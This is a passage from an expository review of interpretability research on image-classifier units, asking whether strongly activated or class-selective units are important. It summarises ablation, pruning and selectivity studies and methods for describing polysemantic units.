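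Real networks show this kind of dependence between units. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) found that pruning ResNet-18 in a fixed order, set by an initial round of ablations, worked clearly worse than measuring the effects again after each round of removals. A unit that seemed dispensable at first can become essential once its substitutes are removed. Measuring activation strength wouldn't detect this either, since two redundant units may both be strongly active.

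Both groups of pruning experiments and the GoogLeNet tests set units to zero, which can give different results from setting them to their average. If a unit outputs 50 for every image, later layers will have biases adjusted to offset that 50, so setting the unit to zero could ruin the output even though the unit carries no information about the image. Replacing it with its average would change nothing. Ablation to zero therefore builds in some agreement between strong activation and large effect, and the correlations for mean activation may be somewhat too high. But this can't fully explain those correlations, because the standard deviation of such a constant unit is zero, and in the 2016 experiments the standard deviation predicted the damage about as well as the mean did.

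Another question is whether to let the network recover after removing units. Researchers usually retrain pruned networks, and the remaining units may take over the work of the removed ones. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) studied how well the loss immediately after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. They removed half the filters in each layer of a network in many random combinations, recorded the training loss after each removal, then retrained the network and measured its accuracy. The study involved about 37,000 trained models.

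Feng and colleagues found that the loss immediately after pruning predicted accuracy after retraining in a very small network, but hardly at all in larger ones. A good predictor would give a strongly negative rank correlation, because higher loss would go with lower accuracy. For the small network, which was trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76 when they removed a fifth of one convolutional layer. It was 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For VGG-19, 71% of the random selections ended up more accurate than the selection that had done the least immediate damage.

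The 2016 pruning experiments hint at the same thing. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet on ImageNet with some retraining after each removal, gradient × activation beat random pruning by at most 4 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

These results are a problem for anyone who prunes and retrains, but they don't undermine ablation as a test of what a particular network uses. Retraining produces a different network. If a network recovers after losing its fur detectors, this shows that they are replaceable, but the original network may still have depended on them for every dog it recognised. Feng and colleagues note that choosing what to remove by how much immediate damage the removal causes still works when no retraining follows. For feature visualisation, the immediate effect is the relevant one, since the pictures describe the network as it is.

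*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between the two kinds of importance, this time for individual weights. Despite the title, its "neurons" are single connections, so the results concern the size of weights and not the strength of activations. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance. Removing the largest 10% and retraining left accuracy 10–20% below its original level, but nearly all the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%.

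### Activation as a baseline in recent work

Researchers still use activation as a baseline for newer measures of relevance. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) include a baseline that adds up the activations of a set of units, and they cite activation maximisation as its inspiration. They want to know how much of the output depends on information passing through units in several layers together, which is a harder question than whether a single unit matters.

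To measure the joint contribution of a unit in one layer and a unit in a later one, researchers take the output with both units present, subtract the outputs without the first and without the second, and add back the output without either. Suppose the score is 12, and the first unit's only effect is to activate the second, which supplies 5 points. Removing either unit or both leaves 7, so the joint contribution is 12 − 7 − 7 + 7 = 5. If the units instead supply 3 and 2 points independently, the joint contribution is 12 − 9 − 10 + 7 = 0. The activations could be identical in both cases, so adding them up can't show which case applies.

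Xiong and colleagues' measure traces paths back through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their activations times their weights. In the earlier example, units A, B and C contributed 0.8, 3 and −2 to the "dog" score, totalling 1.8. Their shares are about 0.44, 1.67 and −1.11, which add up to 1. The relevance of two units together is the sum over all the paths that run through both.

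The table shows how well four measures correlate with the joint contribution. The first column of results is for pairs of units in a small network trained on handwritten digits. The other two are for VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet photographs, one for pairs of channels and one for pairs of larger clusters of activations.

| Measure | Digits, pairs of units | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
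|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
| Sum of each unit's or group's own relevance | 0.46 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing both together | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Relevance of the shared paths | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Activation comes last or joint last in every column. But for pairs of channels, adding up their separate relevance scores does no better than activation, and even removing both channels at once hardly predicts their joint contribution. In the example with a score of 12, removing both units lowers the score by 5 points whether or not they work together. The near-zero correlation for activation is therefore weak evidence about single channels. It does show that strong activation in two channels in different layers of VGG-16 is almost no indication of whether the second uses what the first detects.

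## Are units with a clear preferred input more important?

Papers on feature visualisation tend to show units whose strongest responses all come from one recognisable thing, such as dog faces or beds. Such a unit appears to have a specific function, which might suggest that the network depends on it more than on a unit whose strongest responses come from seemingly unrelated images. Testing this requires measuring how clear a unit's preference is.

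### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted such a measure from neuroscience. Let μ₁ be a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ its average activation on all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

The index is 0 if every class activates the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it. For a convolutional channel, the activations are averaged over all positions before the index is computed.

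| Unit | Average on its top class | Average on other classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 45 | 0.05 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Unit D has by far the strongest activations but is the least selective, while F hardly responds to anything but has a perfect score. Rescaling a unit doesn't change its selectivity, because multiplying both averages by 4 leaves the ratio the same. The index avoids one of the problems with comparing raw activations, but like the pictures, it doesn't depend on the unit's outgoing weights.

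Class selectivity is also only one kind of clear preference. A unit that detects fur has an easily recognisable preferred input, but it responds to many animal classes and so may have a low class selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features like this.

### Ablating selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit or feature map at a time by holding its activation at zero, and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. They chose zero because, perhaps surprisingly, replacing feature maps with their averages did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network.

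If selective units were more important, a unit's selectivity would have a positive rank correlation with the damage done by removing it. In the digit network the correlation was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

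In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Differences between layers may also contribute. Selectivity rose with depth and ablation did more damage in early layers, so pooling all the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. The correlation of −0.428 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that selective units are less important. There is stronger evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, since this finding comes from all three networks and held when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which gives credit to units with information about several classes.

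They concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that looking for optimal inputs for single units, as activation maximisation does, "may be misleading". Their results show that a unit's strong preference for one class is not evidence that the network needs the unit, but give no reason to doubt that an optimised picture shows what the unit responds to.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

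Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage from removing a selective unit is easy to miss in an average over all classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

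These results are compatible because each class contributes only 1/365 of overall accuracy. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. A unit could therefore be essential for recognising youth hostels and still look dispensable when judged by overall accuracy.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the damage, since one of the 365 classes may do badly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units, the worst-affected class typically lost less accuracy. This is better evidence that single units are special than the coherence of their top images, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random mixtures are coherent too.

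Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones. However, removing the more selective units did more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class will be affected most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On networks not used to train it, the model did far better than guessing among 365 classes, but it was right for only 38% of units.

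A selective unit can also make the network worse at recognising other categories. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed single units from the upper layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. In one AlexNet layer, they found 597 units that were more selective than average and whose removal slightly improved overall performance. Removing one of these typically made the network a little worse at recognising the unit's own category and a little better at the others. With 1,000 categories, small gains on the other 999 can outweigh a loss on one.

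Selective units were still useful in combination with others. When Kanda and colleagues kept only 1,000 units in a layer, a mixture of more and less selective ones gave the best accuracy. "Less selective" is relative, because the median selectivity index in that AlexNet layer was 0.90, which means a typical unit's average response to its top category was 19 times that to the rest. Their example of a non-selective unit had an index of 0.71, or a ratio of about 6.

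### Removing sets of units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied how many units a class depends on. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of places, and its last convolutional layer had 512 units. For each class, they ranked these units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed sets of units and tested the network on new images.

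For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other places with 81.4% accuracy. Removing these four units lowered that to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for larger sets.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
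| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy hardly dropped. When those 20 were the only units left in the layer, it could still recognise ski resorts but hardly anything else. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

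These experiments selected units by the damage they caused, so they don't show that a clear preferred input is a good way to find important units. Bau and colleagues investigated that separately. They took the image regions where each unit's activation was in its top 1% and measured how well these overlapped with regions showing any of 1,825 visual concepts, such as "tree" or "airplane". Units that were among the four most important for many classes matched a concept better than units important for one class or none.

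This evidence from strong activations supports the intuition that units with a recognisable preference tend to be important. It doesn't contradict the findings on class selectivity, because a snow detector can help recognise several kinds of places without being selective for any one of them. But the matches are far from perfect. The regions where the "airplane" unit was most active and the regions showing airplanes overlapped in only 9.0% of their combined area.

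Bau and colleagues also chose units by preference and then measured the effect of removing them in a different kind of network, one that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by how closely their activations matched the trees in the generated pictures. Removing the top 20 reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings the same. But a generator's units help to produce the picture, so the match already partly reflects a unit's effect on the output, whereas in a classifier a match with the input only shows what the unit detects.

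### Units that are both selective and strongly active

Selectivity and activation strength may predict importance better together than separately. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) tested this in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The study started with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an image's class from the activations of some of a network's units. If a probe succeeds, those units contain information about the class, but the network may not use it.

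For each class and layer, Hayne and colleagues split the units into four bands by how much more strongly they responded to that class than to others, then split each band into four by average activation, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group. They also removed each group in turn and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

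Probes were accurate both for units that responded much more to the class than to other images and for units that responded much less. Removing the latter had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. One likely reason is that their activations were already near zero for the class, so setting them to zero changed little. Replacing them with their averages might have given a different result.

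Among the units that favoured the class, activation strength made a large difference. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage, often far more than removing neighbouring groups. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The class "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60 places in any layer.

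Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak relationships because they grouped highly active selective units with less active ones, or combined units from different layers. Their result is fairly good evidence that strong activation indicates importance when the units are in the same layer, they favour the class in question, and the test measures performance on that class. But their measure of selectivity is a difference, not a ratio, so it already depends partly on strength. By this measure, unit D in the earlier example scores 5 and unit E scores 4, although E's index is ten times higher. The groups can also be large (256 units in a layer of 4,096), so the result doesn't show that any single unit in a group is important.

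### Ablation experiments from 2026

More recent ablation experiments have mostly measured effects on particular classes or tasks. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired a model's recognition of faces specifically.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares two ways of choosing 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total, using a score for each neuron's impact on a given input. Switching off the 28 neurons whose impact differed most between examples of a target task and random text lowered performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 with the highest average impact, or 28 chosen at random, had a negligible effect. A neuron with a large impact on every input doesn't seem to be especially important for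 the task. The score measures impact rather than activation, so this isn't a direct test of activation strength.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, got a more mixed result with an audio model. They identified class-specific neurons by how often each neuron was active for each class of sound, ignoring how strongly. Removing 22 neurons associated with both angry and happy speech made the model worse at recognising those two emotions. Removing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz improved its recognition of country and pop. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had less effect in both cases, but knowing what activated the selective neurons wasn't enough to predict which classes would change or in which direction.

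### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raise this objection, along with the problem of redundancy. They therefore changed how networks train, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

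They average the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. For example, if α is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing it to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13 if the classification loss stays the same. A positive α rewards selectivity.

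| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Falls by 0.5% |

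Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward had a significant effect, and accuracy fell to about 25% when α was 5.

A network might reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these also became less selective as the penalty increased, so selectivity hadn't just moved into mixtures. In the last two, the highest selectivity hardly changed, so the networks still separated classes there, but no longer with single units.

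These experiments show that a network can classify images well with much less class selectivity than it would normally learn, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. Like retraining after pruning, the penalty produces a different network, which may classify images in a different way. The results also concern overall accuracy, so they don't conflict with what Zhou and colleagues found for single classes.

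According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it is still unclear whether training should discourage units with a single clear meaning. The survey cites one study in which making units less specialised improved performance and another in which specialisation was associated with greater capacity.

### Selectivity early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by following ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

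At several points in training, Ranadive and colleagues removed units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first few epochs than later, but removing units in random order did more damage at every stage of training. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal. Selectivity can therefore be a useful guide even to overall accuracy, at least near the output of this network.

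They then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the early and middle layers. Networks that had the penalty from the start were clearly less accurate. If the penalty began after the first epoch or later, accuracy was almost the same as without it. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from the start of training. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use crude class detectors in earlier ones as a shortcut. This explanation is speculative, but there is good evidence for the timing of the effect, which also supports the earlier point that a unit can matter early in training and lose most of its effect later.

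### Selective units in larger models

Most of these experiments used fairly small image classifiers. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. To judge how clear a vision neuron's preference was, they showed another AI model the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. In larger models, more of the Rosetta Neurons and fewer of the others had top images that shared one.

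Removing the Rosetta Neurons sharply reduced performance, so they are important as a group. However, Dravid and colleagues chose them because they recur across models, and their selectivity may not be why they matter. They also make up a smaller share of larger networks. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons. A researcher who picks out the neurons with the clearest pictures will therefore tend to study a less typical part of the network as models grow.

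## How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses?

A unit's stronger activations each contribute more to the next layer than its weaker ones, but they may also be rare. A few strong responses could account for most of the unit's effect on the network, or the many weaker ones could add up to more.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of each channel's effect comes from its strongest responses, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They set each channel to zero in turn, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network, and recorded how the result changed for each image.

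### The Top Impact measure

For one channel and one image, the impact is

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is a score for each image divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The score is 1 if the network is right only with the channel, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helps with the image.

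Suppose the intact network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 40,000. If removing a channel changes one answer from right to wrong and raises the loss by 1, the impact is 1/40,000. If the answer stays right and the loss rises by 0.01, the impact is 200 times smaller. Images where the network is close to changing its answer therefore have a large effect on the measured impact.

Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's activation, averaged over positions. If β is the fraction of images to include, starting from the strongest, Top Impact is

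TI(β) = (sum of |I| over the top β of images) / (sum of |I| over all images)

If every image had the same effect, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

The table gives average results for channels in the first convolution, in the second and fourth of the four layer groups that follow it, and in all of them together. The last column is the share for all channels divided by the fraction of images.

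| Images included | First convolution | Group 2 | Group 4 | All channels | Effect per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.054% | 0.110% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.319% | 0.574% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 4.160% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 16.53% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 62.08% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

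Individually, strong activations matter more than weak ones. The 100 images with the strongest activations have 7.6 times the average effect, and the effect per image falls steadily down the ranking. But these images are only 0.2% of the data, so together they account for about 1.5% of the channel's total effect. The largest share, 46%, comes from images between the top tenth and the middle of the ranking, which feature visualisation rarely shows.

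Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a unit's strongest responses are not enough to explain it. They note that MILAN, a method that describes units in words, uses only 15 images per unit, and that their own earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, effectively uses 100. The nine images that Zeiler and Fergus showed for each feature map would account for even less.

A small share doesn't by itself make the top images misleading. If a unit's weaker responses also came from dog faces, the top 15 images would describe it well despite accounting for only 0.258% of its effect. Top Impact shows how much of the effect is left to explain, but we also need to know whether the weaker responses come from the same thing as the strongest ones.

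### Early and late layers

In the first convolution, the top 100 images have only 1.6 times the average effect, compared with 10 times in the last group. This makes sense, because almost every photograph contains the edges and colours that early filters detect, while few contain a lobster for a lobster detector to respond to. Ranking images by average activation may also lower the ratio for early layers, because a photograph with one very sharp edge can rank below one with faint edges everywhere.

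The figures for all channels mostly reflect the last group, which has 2,048 of the 3,904 channels. Weighting the first convolution and the four groups equally would lower the share of the top 10% of images from 31% to 22%.

The last group is also the simplest to analyse because each class score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages, as in the networks built for class activation mapping. Setting a channel to zero therefore changes every class score in exact proportion to the channel's average activation. The images that activate a channel most strongly still account for little because there are so few of them. For one channel that Oikarinen and Weng show, the top 0.1% of images have activations above 4.59, and the images between the top 1% and the top 10% have activations from 1.13 to 2.88. Activations in the top 0.1% are a few times stronger, but there are 90 times as many images between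 the top 1% and the top 10%.

### Absolute effects and the choice of zero

Top Impact adds up the sizes of the effects, whether they help or harm. Suppose a channel has an impact of 4 on its strongest image and 1, −1, 1 and −1 on the other four. The sizes add up to 8, so the strongest image accounts for 50% of the total. But the effects on the other four cancel out, so all of the channel's net benefit comes from the strongest image.

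Top Impact uses absolute values, as the pruning experiments do, so that helpful and harmful effects don't cancel. But removing almost any channel will slightly raise or lower the loss on thousands of images, and Top Impact counts all these small changes as part of the channel's effect. A channel could therefore be useful mainly for the images that activate it most strongly and still get a low score. Top Impact measures where a channel changes the loss, which may not be where the network benefits from it.

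The strongest responses' share of the effect also depends on whether ablation sets activations to zero or to their average. For example, a channel might have an activation of 5 on 10 images and 1 on another 90, with an effect proportional to the change in its activation. Setting it to zero gives a total effect of 50 on the strong images and 90 on the weak ones, so the top tenth accounts for 36%. Setting it to its average of 1.4 gives a total effect of 36 on each group, so the top tenth accounts for 50%. Whenever effects are proportional in this way, the images above the average account for exactly half, because deviations above and below an average balance. Ablation to the average would therefore probably give strong responses a larger share for channels like this one, but weaker responses would still account for much of the effect.

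### Removing one range of activations at a time

An earlier experiment used a different method and also found effects across the whole range of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) studied a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then masked one range at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed.

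| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full range of activations affects the network's decisions. That seems right, since masking a range the network ignored would not change its predictions. However, masking the top 0.5% alone changed as many predictions as masking all of range 2. Like Top Impact, this experiment suggests that a single strong activation has a much larger effect than a single weak one, but that weak activations together have a large effect.

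The weakest activations may affect the output without representing anything in particular. La Rosa and colleagues searched for the combination of concepts, such as "sky OR blue", whose locations in the images best matched each range of a unit's activations. In untrained networks, the search repeatedly returned a few combinations of colours and backgrounds. In the trained network, it returned these same combinations for 93% of units in range 1 and 37% in range 2, but for almost none in the three stronger ranges.

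### Units with several meanings

The easiest units to interpret respond to one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a language-model neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. In this example, changing the neuron's activation also shifts the output towards or away from blue things.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so some units must represent several.

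If two features excite a unit about equally, a large enough set of top images will show both. Finding both is harder when one produces much stronger responses than the other. Oikarinen and Weng found an example in unit 136 of ResNet-50's last group. They divided its activations into eight equal ranges between zero and the maximum, and plotted which classes of image fell into each. Snow and skiing dominated at high activations, and dog-like animals appeared at lower ones. Methods that used only the highest activations produced descriptions of snow that left out the dog-like animals.

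Over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs will appear among the weak responses of almost any unit. The plot alone is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a second role. Snow and dogs may also be somewhat related, since sled dogs often appear in snow. Unit 140 is a milder case. It responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different strengths, so a description based on its top images would correctly identify birds but be too narrow.

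La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand to estimate how often units respond to unrelated concepts at different strengths. About 85% had unrelated concepts across their five activation ranges, such as a unit that matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. An earlier study, looking only at the strongest activations, had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units. Much of the increase may come from the stricter test, because a unit counts as polysemantic if any of its five ranges doesn't fit the others. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgements are subjective.

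Whether the things a unit responds to seem related can depend on the vocabulary available to describe them. Oikarinen and Weng's method labelled another unit with coral reefs, fish and digital clocks when it could use only ImageNet's class names and their broader categories. With a larger vocabulary, it gave "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium", "darkness" and "digital clock". The unit may simply respond to things that glow in the dark.

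### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe each unit with a formula that predicts its activation on any image. If P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, the prediction is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + constant

One unit's formula is 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. The predicted activation is 2.92 for a photograph of a lobster, 1.77 for a photograph of a flute, and 0.47 for a photograph with neither.

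The concept probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method chooses the weights that minimise the squared error over all images in a training set. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02. ResNet-50 units get between four and five concepts each on average.

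The formula is fitted to all the images and underestimates the lobster unit's strongest responses, which are around 6 or higher, about twice what it predicts for a lobster. Most images with lobsters produce much weaker responses, so the weight that fits all the images best is too low for the strongest responses.

To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng used a second, larger SigLIP model to predict, from each explanation, a unit's activations on 10,000 new images. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real activations and by an ablation score, which is based on how much the loss on each image changes when the predicted activations replace the real ones in the network. The ablation score is 1 if the loss on every image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the unit's average activation.

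| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums clearly did best, but even the best recovered only about 7% of what the network loses when the unit's average replaces its real activations. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many units have no simple explanation, although a better vocabulary or predictor would also help. The correlation was also lower in the earlier groups, between 0.22 and 0.27 for the SigLIP version.

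Using related models to write and test the explanations may have favoured the SigLIP version. When a model from the older CLIP family made the predictions instead, the SigLIP version's correlation fell to 0.30 but was still the highest.

### Does covering the full range make explanations better?

The weighted sums also had an advantage unrelated to the activation range, since they used several concepts and the other methods used one. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the SigLIP version, when limited to a single concept, had a correlation of 0.24 on the same units, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Most of the improvement from 0.19 to 0.38 therefore seems to come from using more concepts, which matters because a unit's weaker responses often involve different things.

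They then tested five methods, using one concept per unit. Paid raters marked which images contained the concept, and the researchers calculated how well these marks correlated with the unit's activations. They chose the images so that 90 per unit were enough to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset. The average correlation over 100 units in each of two networks was 0.19 for the weighted-sum method, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, and about 0.12 for the other three. Two of those three used large language models to write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues suggest that these descriptions were often too specific because they were based on the strongest responses. This is plausible, but the methods differ in other ways too, including their vocabularies.

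Their automated results include a more direct test. Compositional explanations describe a unit's strongest activations with a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", and La Rosa and colleagues' method does the same for each of five activation ranges. On ResNet-50, covering all five ranges raised the correlation only from 0.14 to 0.15, although it used five times as many concepts. Covering the whole range therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though a vocabulary with few names for animal species may have limited both methods.

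How researchers score explanations can also hide the problem. They usually show people a unit's top images and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this test can accept descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a unit responds to the dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures, but not to the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so it scores as well as the correct answer, "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods by randomly adding wrong labels to correct concepts, doubling the number of images each concept covered. Judging only the top images never detected the change, while correlation over all images detected it more than 99% of the time. Using an equal mix of top and random images, a common compromise, detected it only about 60% of the time.

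However, scores for different ranges are hard to compare. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, extended the five-range method to any concepts a user names, using a model that finds them in images. The overlap between the concepts and the activations was 0.21 in the weakest range and 0.08 in the strongest. The higher score doesn't mean that the weak activations had clearer meanings, because weak activations tend to cover large areas, as do colours and backgrounds, so they can overlap a good deal by chance.

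Some newer methods still start from a unit's strongest activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts a unit's strongly activating image patches into clusters and assigns concepts to each cluster separately. This can reveal two meanings that both produce strong responses, but would probably miss the dogs in unit 136. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and refine concepts, and acknowledges that the search can get stuck on the highest-scoring concept and miss a unit's secondary features.

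Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to any sharp cut-off between images that count and images that don't. Their alternative keeps every natural image but makes those with stronger activations more likely. If p(x) is the normal probability of an image and a(x) is the activation, the new probability is proportional to

p(x) · exp(βa(x))

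where β now sets how strongly the method favours high activations. With β at 1, an image with an activation of 3 gets about 20 times the weight of an image with an activation of 0. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, they compared this with a cut-off that gave the same average activation. When they raised the target average slightly, from 7 to 7.08, about 3.5% of the probability moved to different inputs under the cut-off and 1.9% under the reweighting.

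They then use an image generator to sample from the new distribution. Like other sampling methods, this avoids the problem with Huszár's grey square. The samples still depend on β, though. For a unit like 136, they would mostly show snow if β were large, and the dogs would probably appear only if β were small.

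## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its strongest responses?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to an image they haven't seen. Researchers can therefore test feature visualisation by showing people the images that activate a unit most strongly, asking them to predict how it responds to new ones, and counting the correct answers.

### Choosing between two photographs

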